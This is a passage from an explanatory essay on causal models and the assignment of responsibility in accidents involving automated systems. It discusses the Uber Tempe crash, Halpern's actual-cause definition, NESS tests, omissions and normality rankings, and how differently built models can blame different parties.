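If a modeller treats Uber's configuration of the car as part of the situation and makes B exogenous, every variable keeps its value and the car still hits Herzberg. But the modeller can no longer intervene on B, so Uber's decision to disable the brake is no longer a possible cause in the model. The software and the operator remain possible causes. So does E, the variable for whether Volvo's brake acts, because setting E to 1 still prevents the collision. A reader of the results would learn that the collision happened because Volvo's brake did not act, but not that Uber had switched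 it off.

If the modeller also makes S exogenous, the operator's failure to brake is the only remaining cause apart from the intermediate steps E and T. Every equation still gives the right value for that night. The other causes drop out because of how the modeller classified the variables.

The model's boundary can also move outwards to include a second operator. Let A be 1 if the first operator is watching the road and so brakes in time, and let M be 1 if the second operator brakes in time. The equation for human braking is now D = A ∨ M. On the night of the crash, A and M were both 0. Setting M to 1 gives D = 1, T = 1 and P = 0, so the absence of a second operator who braked is a but-for cause, and Uber's earlier cut from two operators to one becomes relevant.

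That result holds only if a second operator would have been watching. A more careful modeller writes M = R ∧ W, where R is 1 if Uber assigns a second operator and W is 1 if that person would have been alert enough to brake. R was 0, and setting it to 1 prevents the collision only if W is 1. No log of that night can show the value of W, because there was no second operator in the car. The best available evidence would be how two-person crews had behaved on other drives.

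The rebuilt model leaves out Herzberg's own conduct, because P = ¬T assumes that she is in the road. We can include it by writing P = K ∧ ¬T, where K is 1 if she crosses in front of the car. Setting K to 0 gives P = 0, so her crossing is a but-for cause. This does not show that she was at fault, since K would also be a but-for cause if she had been on a crosswalk with the signal in her favour. A judgement of fault needs a rule about who should have given way, which the equations do not contain.

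| Version of the model | But-for causes, apart from E and T |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt model | Uber's disabling of the brake; the software; the operator |
| B exogenous | The software; the operator |
| B and S exogenous | The operator |
| D = A ∨ M | All three in the rebuilt model; the operator's inattention; the lack of a second operator who braked |
| P = K ∧ ¬T | All three in the rebuilt model; Herzberg's crossing |

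A longer list of causes does not make any of its members less of a cause, or show that one version of the model is better than another. But the table does suggest that the conduct of everyone whose part in the harm is in dispute should be endogenous. In the rebuilt model, for example, V is endogenous and the collision still happens when V is set to 0, which is a reason to leave Volvo's working brake off the list. If V had been exogenous, we could not have inferred anything from its absence.

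### When the exogenous variables must be independent

Two exogenous variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change how probable each value of the other is. Whether they need to be independent depends on the question being asked.

Suppose a test car has a camera and a human driver, and hits a pedestrian if and only if both fail to detect her in time. Let C be 1 if the camera detects her in time, D be 1 if the driver does, and P be 1 if the car hits her. Then C = U_C, D = U_D and P = ¬(C ∨ D), where U_C and U_D are external variables. A dark road makes both the camera and the driver more likely to miss her, so U_C and U_D are not independent.

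After a crash in which investigators know that both missed her, how often the two failures coincide on other nights makes no difference, because the calculation uses only the values from that night. Both exogenous variables are 0. Setting either C or D to 1 prevents the collision, so both failures are but-for causes.

If darkness makes both a car's camera and its driver more likely to miss a pedestrian, treating their failures as independent can greatly understate the chance of a crash. Suppose that one drive in ten takes place on a dark road, where the camera and the driver each miss half of the pedestrians, and that neither misses anyone on a lit road. Suppose also that, in the dark, a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. Over all drives, each misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. An engineer who treated the two failures as independent would calculate the chance that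 both miss the same pedestrian as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one in 40.

The same mistake leads to wrong inferences when investigators know only part of the context. Suppose the log shows that the camera missed a pedestrian, who jumped clear, and the video of the driver is lost. The camera in this example fails only in the dark, so the road must have been dark, and the chance that the driver also missed her is 50 per cent. Investigators who assumed that the two failures were independent would put the chance at 5 per cent.

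The remedy is to add a variable for darkness with arrows to both C and D. The remaining exogenous variables, such as a smudged lens or a yawn, can then reasonably be treated as independent. Darkness may be exogenous if nobody disputes the lighting. If the question is whether the city should have lit the road, darkness has to be endogenous, and intervening to light the road then prevents the collision.

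In Kacianka and Pretschner's seven-variable model, Uber influences both the software (S) and Volvo's brake (E). This common influence is a confounder, so an analyst who compared many drives to estimate how much the software affects the car's path would mix in the effect of the brake. The analyst can remove the distortion by holding either Uber's choice or the state of the brake fixed, so the car need not log both for this purpose. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that such reasoning can save storage and protect privacy. An engineer should apply it cautiously, because after a crash an investigator may ask a different question and need the value that the car never recorded.

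### How far back to trace the causes

The operator has an employer, the software was designed and trained by people, and a regulator oversees both. Each of them also had reasons for acting as they did, so the analysis has to stop tracing causes somewhere. Accident researchers faced this problem long before there were self-driving cars. In *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents* (1984), Jacques Leplat, a work psychologist in Paris, and Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, treated the stopping point as a practical decision. They observed that investigators typically stop at a broken component if it is easy to replace, and go further only when special circumstances point to a fault in its design or production.

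One of Leplat and Rasmussen's examples is a lorry accident. A driver's usual lorry has broken down, so he takes an unfamiliar one, which turns out to have faulty brakes. The lorry is also overloaded. Roadworks have closed his usual route, and the detour has an unexpectedly steep slope. He loses control, hits a wall and is severely injured. Leplat and Rasmussen draw such accidents as a tree in which an arrow from X to Y means that Y would not have happened without X. The breakdown, the brakes, the load, the roadworks and the slope are therefore each a but-for cause of the accident.

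The tree contains only variations, meaning departures from how the work normally goes. When a drilling machine catches a worker's clothing, the tree includes the loose clothing but usually not the turning of the drill. This gives investigators a usable boundary between background and possible causes, but it can exclude dangerous habits because they are not departures from normal. If the firm overloaded its lorries every day, the overloading might never enter the tree. Leplat and Rasmussen allow investigators to add normal conditions that help explain the accident.

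Rasmussen (1989), in *The Role of Error in Organizing Behaviour*, uses the term "stop rule" for the principle that ends the search for causes. The rule affects which causes an investigator finds, and it depends on whether the purpose is to explain the accident, identify a responsible person or improve safety. In the lorry accident, an explanation would include the roadworks. Someone looking for a responsible person would probably ignore them and ask who loaded the lorry and who let it leave with bad brakes. A safety manager might look past the individuals and ask why nobody checks replacement vehicles, since fixing that would also prevent other accidents. Leplat and Rasmussen recommend this last approach, and suggest comparing the trees of many accidents to find changes that would have broken the causal chain in several of them.

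The official responses to the Tempe crash fit this pattern. The NTSB, which investigates to prevent accidents, traced the crash to Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight. The criminal case ended with the operator's guilty plea.

Rasmussen's *Event analysis and the problem of causality* describes the stop rule, which determines where an analysis stops tracing causes back, as pragmatic and counts it among several basic difficulties with causal models of accidents. In a structural causal model, the stop rule becomes the line between endogenous and exogenous variables, so a model built for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. A model built for a prosecution may have no variable for the training budget. One built to improve safety may make every human error exogenous, because people will always make some, and it would be useless for deciding whether a particular operator was negligent.

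Ending an investigation at the first broken part has become harder to defend. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on industrial accidents, argues that more losses now come from interactions between components that all work as designed. It lists software requirements, cultural flaws and poor management decisions among the causal factors. One of its cases is the Texas City refinery, where management discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. In Tempe, an investigator looking only for broken parts would have missed the one-second pause before emergency braking, which worked as Uber had designed it.

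Extending the model further back makes its conclusions less certain. Suppose we include the regulator and reason that if Arizona had required two operators, Uber would have complied, the second operator would have been watching, that person would have warned or braked in time, and the car would have missed Herzberg. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A modeller can always add another variable, but the evidence for the equations usually gets weaker with distance from the crash.

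Tracing further back can also make a cause disappear under the but-for test. In the rebuilt model, the software's failure to brake is a but-for cause. Suppose the software would have braked only if Uber had designed it both to expect people away from crosswalks (Q) and to remember an object's earlier positions (H), so that S = Q ∧ H. Q and H were both 0. Changing either one alone leaves S at 0, so neither design decision is a but-for cause, even though changing both would have prevented the collision. Counting these decisions as causes requires a more permissive definition of cause.

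### Agents whose choices other people shaped

Philosophers usually use stories about manipulation to ask whether an agent is still responsible when somebody else arranged for it to act as it did. Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* sets out a well-known pair of these stories. Danny finds a wallet containing $500, deliberates and keeps the money. He lives in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature together guarantee this choice. Manny lives the same life and makes the same choice, but a goddess named Diana assembled the cell he grew from so that he would take the money thirty years later.

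Many people feel that Manny is not responsible for the theft. If there is no relevant difference between the two men, Danny is not responsible either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true, can take the "hard line" and insist that Manny is responsible, or take the "soft line" and find a relevant difference between him and Danny.

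The equations for Danny and Manny are nearly the same. X is the decision to keep the money and Y is the theft, with Y = X. X takes its value from an exogenous variable in Danny's model and from Diana's decision in Manny's. Setting X to 0 prevents the theft in both cases, so each man's decision is a but-for cause. Diana's decision is also a cause of the theft, but only if the modeller gives it an endogenous variable. If the modeller treats it as background instead, Manny's model becomes identical to Danny's.

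The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias take the soft line by adding a test for which cause is the *source* of an action. The source is the cause with the most dependable connection to the outcome. They assess dependability by how wide a range of interventions on the cause lets us predict the outcome, and by how many changes in the surroundings the connection would survive. A police officer turning up might have stopped Danny but would not have stopped Diana's plan, because she would have foreseen the officer and arranged things differently. Diana is therefore the source of Manny's theft, while Danny is the source of his own.

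Tierney and Glick object that the two measures can identify different people as the source. When a mafia boss hires an assassin, the assassin's decision can take many forms, such as poison on Thursday or a gun on Friday, and each predicts how the murder happens. The boss decides little more than whether to hire someone, and whom. The assassin is therefore the source by the first measure, but the boss is the source by the second, because the payment gives the assassin a reason to persist when circumstances change. Tierney and Glick argue that any way of ranking the measures either gives implausible verdicts about responsibility or undermines the reply to the manipulation argument. The objection also matters for accident models, where a developer may have the more dependable connection in one respect and an operator in the other.

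In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue instead that determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future perfectly. If they are right, Diana's foresight is an extra assumption, and the two stories differ in more than her presence.

Ordinary judgements of responsibility depend on what set the person off. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments, each with 480 participants, using six stories about a death at the end of a causal chain. In one story, a tourist drops a drug into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes him want to kill, and he knocks a table over to kill the man across from him. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills the man to avoid being scalded. Across the six stories, participants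 rated the killer's responsibility at 5.7 out of 7 when an animal or object had set him off and 3.5 when another person had manipulated him. Their ratings of whether he *caused* the death fell less, from 6.0 to 4.5, so they still tended to agree that he caused it.

In further experiments, it made little difference whether the first person in the chain was human, acted intentionally or foresaw the effect on the second. The rating dropped most when the manipulator bypassed the second person's own mental states, for instance by implanting a desire. It was 5.4 when the manipulator brought about the death by changing the killer's surroundings, and 3.6 when the manipulator brought about the same death by bypassing the killer's mental states. The stories are far-fetched and the results concern opinions, so they cannot settle who is responsible. They do suggest that a model needs to show how one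 agent influenced another, which an arrow between two variables does not show.

Every AI system has designers, so the dispute is hard to avoid. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They still doubt that such robots would be responsible, because they think responsibility depends partly on how an agent acquired its capacities. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who compares pairs of people with identical minds, one of whom developed her values herself while the other got hers through manipulation. In his view, only the first is autonomous. But parents and teachers shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts many of his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but later gives up nearly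 all of them and becomes a peace activist. If a robot could change in the same way, as their assumption seems to allow, it is not clear why having been built in a factory should permanently count against its being responsible.

An investigator can build a model without resolving this. Whichever side is right, the developer's decision and the system's action should both be endogenous, so that either can turn out to be a cause. Leaving out the developer's decision would settle the question in the developer's favour, and leaving out the system's action would hide the step at which an operator might have intervened. The model should also distinguish an agent that started something from one that passed it on. *AUDITA* does this by flagging as a "conduit" any party whose messages faithfully relay what it received. If one AI agent forwards another's order to open a valve, the forwarded message can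 still be a cause of the flood, but the flag directs investigators to whoever gave the order.

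## When does an action or omission count as a cause of the harm?

Under the but-for test, neither of the two design decisions that together kept Uber's software from braking counts as a cause of the harm in the Tempe crash. Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause can cover such decisions. It still compares what happened with what would have happened, but it allows an investigator to hold other facts fixed and change several things at once.

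Suppose a robot arm in a factory takes commands from a picking program, which moves parts, and a cleaning program, which sends the arm to a wash station. A worker is inside the arm's cage, repairing a sensor, when both programs wrongly send a start command. The arm swings round and injures her. Let C1 be 1 if the picking program sends a command, C2 be 1 if the cleaning program does, and H be 1 if the arm hits the worker.

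### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose first that the two commands arrive together and either alone would have moved the arm, so the harm is overdetermined. The equation is H = C1 ∨ C2, with C1 and C2 both 1. If we set C1 to 0, H is still 1 because of C2, and if we set only C2 to 0, H is still 1 because of C1. Neither command is therefore a but-for cause, and each program's developer can truthfully say that the worker would have been hurt anyway.

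Now suppose that the arm executes whichever command arrives first and ignores any other until it has finished moving. The picking command arrives a fraction of a second before the cleaning command, so the picking command moves the arm and the cleaning command has no effect. This is called preemption. Without the picking command, the cleaning command would have moved the arm and injured the worker, so the but-for test does not count the picking command as a cause of the injury, even though that command moved the arm.

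### Halpern's three conditions

In Halpern's definition, a cause is a set of one or more events, written X = x. It is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a model M and context u, if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened: `(M, u) ⊨ X = x` and `(M, u) ⊨ φ`.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables whose actual values were w, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w removes the outcome: `(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ`.
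3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the main test of causation. The set W can be empty, which reduces the condition to the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. If W is not empty, the investigator may hold its variables only at their actual values. The third condition excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

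When either command is enough to move the arm, the picking command alone does not meet the second condition. The only other variable we could hold fixed is C2, and holding it at 1 keeps H at 1. Changing both commands to 0 makes H 0, and no smaller change does this. The pair is therefore the cause, and each command is what Halpern calls *part* of a cause. By the same reasoning, Uber's two design decisions are a joint cause of the software's failure to brake.

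Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also let the investigator set other variables to values they did not actually have. We could then suppose that the cleaning program had sent nothing, and the picking command would be a cause by itself. Halpern sees an advantage in naming the two commands as a pair, because this distinguishes the accident from one in which the arm needed both commands to move. In that case, each command would be a but-for cause, and correcting either program alone would have protected the worker, which is not true here. Chockler noted in 2016 that work on checking hardware and software designs still relied on the older version. Readers of output from a tool based on this work need to know which version it uses, because the older one lists the commands as two separate causes and the newer one lists them as a pair.

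Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on amounts. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company's dumping is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the two companies' dumping is a joint cause. If it takes 80, only A's dumping is a cause, because B's 60 kilograms were neither enough alone nor needed alongside A's 100. Halpern observes that B would typically still count as a contributor in law, and suggests that degrees of responsibility may handle this better than a yes-or-no definition of cause.

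### Finding the command that moved the arm

To analyse preemption, we need variables that record which command moved the arm. Let A1 be 1 if the picking command moves it and A2 be 1 if the cleaning command does. The equations are:

- A1 = C1
- A2 = C2 ∧ ¬A1
- H = A1 ∨ A2

Both programs sent a command, so C1 and C2 are 1. That gives A1 = 1, A2 = 1 ∧ 0 = 0 and H = 1.

| Change | Held at its actual value | A1 | A2 | H |
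|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C1 = 0 | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 = 0 | A2 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 = 0 | Nothing, or any of the others | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows that the picking command is a cause. The cleaning command did not in fact move the arm, so we may hold A2 at 0, and the worker is then safe without the picking command. We cannot show in the same way that the cleaning command is a cause, because A1 stays at 1 whatever the cleaning program does. The two commands are not a joint cause either, because the picking command meets the conditions alone.

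Without A1 and A2, the model would again be H = C1 ∨ C2, which doesn't distinguish between the two commands. Halpern concludes that, in general, a model can separate a cause from a preempted alternative only if it has a variable whose value depends on which one caused the harm. In a shooting, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered. For the robot arm, it is the record of which command the motor controller carried out. A factory that logs only the commands its programs send, and not the one the arm carries out, will lack the evidence to set A1 and A2.

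Finding the right variables to hold fixed is easy in a model this small. Halpern proves that, in general, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set of variables, but no known method quickly finds a set that works in every model. With just 20 other variables, there are about a million sets to try.

### Everyone who did nothing

Suppose only the picking program sent a command, and a supervisor with a halt button did not press it. If S = 1 means that the supervisor presses the button, the equation for the injury is H = C1 ∧ ¬S. Setting S to 1 prevents the injury, so the supervisor's omission is a but-for cause. Halpern's definition treats omissions the same way as actions.

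But suppose 99 other people in the building could also have halted the arm, by pulling a plug or running to an emergency button. If we give each of them a variable, the equation becomes H = C1 ∧ ¬(S ∨ E1 ∨ … ∨ E99). S and all the E variables were 0, and setting any one of them to 1 prevents the injury. An accountant among the 99 who stayed at her desk is now a cause of the injury in the same sense as the supervisor. Halpern's conditions cannot exclude her, because every but-for cause meets them.

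The modeller can leave the other 99 people out of the model. Halpern does this with a similar story, in which a patient's doctor forgets to treat him and 99 other doctors in the hospital also do nothing. This gives the expected answer, but only because the modeller decided in advance whose inaction mattered.

A stricter definition of omission helps a little. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) say that an agent omits an action only if the agent could have performed it at that moment and did not. An employee asleep at home therefore did not omit to stop the arm, and neither did a monitoring program without permission to send a halt. The technician walking past the emergency button did omit to stop the arm, as did anyone else within reach. Berreby and colleagues accept that a single failure to act may involve a great many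 omissions.

### Ranking what is normal

The usual reply to the problem of omissions is to add information about what is normal. Halpern describes a version he developed with Hitchcock, in which the modeller ranks *worlds* by how normal they are. A world is a complete assignment of values to the model's variables, and some pairs of worlds may be incomparable. Halpern's second condition then also requires that the world in which the outcome disappears be at least as normal as the actual one.

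For Billy and the doctors, the ranking runs from most to least normal as follows:

1. No doctor has Billy as a patient, and none treats him.
2. One doctor has Billy as a patient and treats him.
3. One doctor has Billy as a patient, and nobody treats him.
4. One doctor has Billy as a patient, and a different doctor treats him.

The third world is the actual one. If Billy's own doctor had treated him, we would be in the second world, which is more normal, so that doctor's omission is a cause of Billy's continuing illness. If one of the other 99 had treated him, we would be in the fourth world, which is less normal, so their omissions are not causes. In the factory, the supervisor's job is to watch the arm, and a world in which she halts it is more normal than one in which she lets it hit someone, so her omission remains a cause. A world in which the accountant leaves her desk and runs to the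 cage is less normal, so the accountant's omission is not a cause.

The ranking can draw on how often things happen, moral rules, agreed conventions or legal standards. In one of Halpern's examples, a seat belt that broke in a crash could be a cause of the passenger's death if it was weaker than the legal minimum. If it met the minimum and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash.

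These sources can conflict. Suppose that supervisors on the night shift watch forty arms each and have got used to ignoring alerts. If a supervisor does nothing, her omission is normal by frequency and so not a cause, but it is a cause if we go by her duties, because she should have pressed the button. A ranking based only on frequency would therefore clear people wherever neglect had become routine. Leplat and Rasmussen's accident trees have the same weakness. Duties seem the better basis for deciding who should answer for a harm, but the modeller then has to know who owed what to whom before looking for causes.

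Halpern acknowledges the worry that normality rankings give the modeller too much freedom. Anyone who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world as more normal than every world in which B does not occur. He replies that psychologists have studied what people regard as normal, so a ranking can be challenged with evidence. This is a reasonable defence against an arbitrary ranking, but a weaker one when two parties to a dispute each have a plausible ranking.

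### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative to the but-for test from the work of Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS), meaning that some set of actual conditions that includes the event was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without the event. The test handles overdetermination easily. The picking command was enough by itself to move the arm, and an empty set of conditions was not, so the picking command is a cause. The cleaning command is a cause by the same argument, without any need to treat the two commands as a pair.

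Halpern's main objection is that "sufficient" has no clear meaning here. He uses Wright's example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking poisoned tea seems sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poisoning a cause. Wright replies that the set of conditions must also include that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and she was not. Halpern answers that adding this condition does not make the set more sufficient, because if Claire poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, Pamela dies whether or not she is still alive when the poison takes effect.

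*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses structural equations to define "sufficient" exactly. A set of facts is sufficient for a variable's value if that variable's equation yields the value whatever values the other endogenous variables take. An event is a direct NESS cause if it is necessary for the sufficiency of some set of actual facts, and it is a NESS cause if a chain of direct causes connects it to the outcome. Each link must hold in the actual case, so the poison is not a cause of Pamela's death, because a step between them never occurred. The cleaning command in the preemption case is not a cause for the same reason, since it never moved the arm.

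The NESS test can also misidentify causes when direct causes are linked in a chain. Suppose that the picking program correctly issues no command and the cleaning command moves the arm. C1 = 0 is a direct cause of A1 = 0. A1 = 0 and C2 = 1 are together sufficient for A2 = 1, but C2 = 1 alone is not, because a picking command could have blocked the cleaning command. A2 = 1 is then sufficient for H = 1. Each link is valid, so the picking program's not issuing a command counts as a NESS cause of the injury, which is absurd because a picking command would also have injured the worker.

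Beckers's *counterfactual* NESS definition adds a condition to prevent this. An event is a cause only if it is a NESS cause along some path of variables and it had an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. The picking program's silence leads to the injury through A1 and A2. A picking command would have led to it through A1 alone, which is part of that path, so the silence is not a cause. In the original preemption case, the picking command led to the injury through A1. Silence would have led to it through A1 and A2, which is not part of the shorter path, so the command remains a cause.

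| Event in the robot-arm model | But-for | Halpern | NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking command, when both commands arrive together | No | Only jointly | Yes | Yes |
| Picking command, when it arrives first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaning command, when it arrives second | No | No | No | No |
| Picking program's silence, when the cleaning command moves the arm | No | No | Yes | No |

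### Obeying an order to do harm

Halpern's definition and Beckers's differ more sharply when one agent acts on another's instruction. Suppose that the picking program's command also triggers a command from the cleaning program, so that C2 = C1, and that H = C1 ∨ C2 as before. Setting C1 to 0 makes C2 and H 0, so the picking command is a but-for cause. The cleaning command is not a cause under Halpern's definition, because H stays at 1 if we change C2 alone. It is not part of a joint cause either, because the picking command meets the conditions by itself. Under Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, both commands are causes, because each was enough to move the arm.

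*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* takes this case from Rosenberg and Glymour, two critics of Halpern, whose version is about a gang. The leader orders his men to join him in a murder, they all shoot at once, and any one of the bullets would have killed the victim. Under Halpern's definition, only the leader caused the death. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable, because responsibility normally requires causation and the other gunmen would therefore escape responsibility. Beckers agrees and counts this as a reason to prefer his own definition.

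Halpern's verdict has some merit, because an engineer who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know that stopping the leader would have saved the victim and stopping one gunman would not. Halpern can also count the gunmen as causes by adding a variable for how the outcome came about, as he does for a forest fire with two sufficient sources. In the robot arm example, let K be 1 if the picking command moves the arm without help from the cleaning command, so that K = C1 ∧ ¬C2 and H = K ∨ C2. H has the same value as before in every context. But K was actually 0, and if we hold it there and set C2 to 0, H becomes 0, so the cleaning command is now a cause. This answers the objection, but only for a modeller who already thinks that how the arm came to move is important. For assigning responsibility to an agent that carried out a harmful order, Beckers's definition gives the better answer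 without needing the extra variable.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. In a story of Halpern and Pearl's, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Everyone agrees that A did not cause the death, and Halpern and Pearl revised their 2001 definition partly because it implied that he did. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* adds that C shoots only if B does not. If A had left the gun unloaded and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have shot and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him, so A's loading the gun is now part of a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Beckers argues that loading the gun had no part in the death because nobody fired it. This is more convincing than the defense that loading it closed off a way for the prisoner to survive.

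### The bodyguard's antidote

A story about a bodyguard raises a problem that none of these definitions solves. In its simpler version, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it, and the man survives. He survives if B ∨ N, where B is 1 when the bodyguard adds the antidote and N is 1 when there is no poison. The robot arm with two sufficient commands has the same equation, so the antidote and the lack of poison are joint causes of his survival under Halpern's definition, even though most people would say that the antidote did nothing.

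Halpern concludes that equations alone cannot determine what caused what, because the antidote and robot cases have the same equations but require different answers. Ranking possible worlds by how normal they are can distinguish the two. The antidote makes a difference only if somebody poisons the coffee, and a world with a poisoning is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote does not count as a cause. The robot commands can count as causes because they make a difference when compared with a world where neither program issues a command while a worker is in the cage. That world is at least as normal as the actual one, since the programs should have issued no command.

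In the harder version, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Let P be 1 if there is poison. Then P = B, and the man survives if B ∨ ¬P. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and he would have survived anyway, so the antidote is not a but-for cause of his survival. But if we hold P at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, he dies. Under Halpern's definition, the antidote is therefore a cause of his survival, even though the poison it countered would not have been there without it.

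Machines can produce the same pattern. Suppose a robot arm's planning software moves the arm close to workers only when an automatic brake is on, and the brake then stops the arm just before it hits one of them. By the same calculation, the brake is a cause of the worker's safety. The brake's manufacturer could list this as a prevented injury, even though the worker would have been in no danger without the brake.

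Halpern concedes that his definition gives the wrong answer here and again appeals to normality. The antidote makes a difference only in a world where the assassin poisons the coffee and there is no antidote, which contradicts the story and is arguably abnormal. But a world cannot be excluded just because it contradicts the story. Beckers discusses a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee does not. The trainee's shot plainly caused the death, yet it makes a difference only in a world where neither of them shoots, which contradicts the story just as much. The two stories have the same equations, with the antidote in place of the trainee's shot and the absence of poison in place of the supervisor's shot. They differ in that poisoning people is wrong and rare, while not shooting them is neither. The appeal to normality therefore works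 only if the ranking of worlds includes that kind of judgement.

Because the equations match, Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition also makes the antidote a cause of survival. A definition that Beckers and Joost Vennekens proposed in 2017 avoids this, but it has the worse result that the trainee's shot is not a cause of the victim's death. One could also accept the verdict, on the grounds that the antidote did neutralise real poison. A bodyguard who knew about the arrangement would still deserve no credit, but the reason would be his knowledge.

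Normality works less well when agents react to one another and the model gives them few options. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes a bodyguard who can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. He chooses the water, the assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death under Halpern's definition. Yet he could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would always have poisoned the other drink. Suppose we rank a world with poison and antidote in the same drink as less normal than the actual one, because the assassin was watching. The bodyguard's choice then no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the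 assassin's, because his only alternative in the model was to poison the water. If the model also let the assassin use no poison, his choice would count as a cause and the bodyguard's would not, because a world without poison is more normal than the actual one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a different definition, which needs no ranking for this case. They look for a smallest set of actions that has to be fixed or changed to alter the outcome. An action in that set is a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it. Otherwise, it is a background condition. Changing the assassin's action alone saves the victim, so the smallest set leaves out the bodyguard. The definition still gives the wrong answer in the original antidote story, because the smallest set there contains both agents' actions, and only the bodyguard's information stays the same.

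They also simulated the card game Goofspiel to test how often Halpern's definition breaks their requirements. In a version with 12 actions, most games had at least 13 causes of the outcome under Halpern's definition. In most of them, two or more actions counted as parts of causes although the player would have had different information when choosing them. Whether these cases are mistakes depends on whether one accepts the requirements, but the simulations show that they are common when agents respond to each other's moves.

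## Can two defensible models of the same accident blame different parties?

Investigators who agree on a definition of actual cause can still disagree about who caused a harm if they model it differently. Under Halpern's definition, A is a cause of B only relative to a particular model and context. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, the philosopher Jenn McDonald argues that any account of causation based on such models makes causation a relation between a cause, an effect and some third thing.

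Some of this relativity is harmless. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, imagine asking four experts about a serious traffic accident. An engineer blames the road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. The experts have chosen different variables, and all four can be right, since one crash can have many causes. The relativity is more of a problem when two models include the same action but it counts as a cause in only one of them.

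### The computer that was not driving

Suppose a warehouse truck has two control computers, one from supplier A and one from supplier B, and a selector switch that determines which of them drives. The selector is set to B. Both computers wrongly send a command to move forward while a worker is standing in front of the truck, and it hits him. Let A and B be 1 if each supplier's computer sends the command, K be 1 if the selector is set to B and 0 if it is set to A, and H be 1 if the truck hits the worker. The equation is:

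- H = (A ∧ ¬K) ∨ (B ∧ K)

A, B and K were all 1. Setting B to 0 prevents the collision, so B's command is a but-for cause. Setting only A to 0 does not prevent it, and neither does setting only K to 0, because A's computer would then have driven the truck forward. Setting both A and K to 0 does prevent it, so A's command and the selector's position are a joint cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. Supplier A can reasonably object that its computer was not connected to the motor at the time.

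An investigator can answer this complaint by adding two variables that record whose command reached the motor. In this *routing model*, RA = A ∧ ¬K, RB = B ∧ K, and H = RA ∨ RB. RA was actually 0, so we may hold it there. If we then set K to 0, RB and H become 0. The selector's position is now a cause by itself, so its combination with supplier A's command is no longer minimal, and A's command is no longer part of a cause.

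But a different pair of added variables gives the opposite result. Suppose B's command opens a gate in the motor controller. With the gate open, the motor runs if A sends a command or the selector is set to B. With the gate shut, it runs only if A sends a command and the selector is set to A. In this *gate model*, G1 = B ∧ (A ∨ K), G2 = ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬K, and H = G1 ∨ G2. Setting K to 0 now leaves G1 at 1, because A's command keeps the motor running. To prevent the collision we have to change A as well, so A and K are again a joint cause.

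| Model | B's command | Selector set to B | A's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four variables | Cause | Only jointly | Only jointly |
| Routing | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Gate | Cause | Only jointly | Only jointly |

The routing and gate models give the same value of H for all eight combinations of A, B and K, so no test that only changes the commands and the selector can distinguish them. An engineer would have to open the controller and, for example, cut the wire from A's computer.

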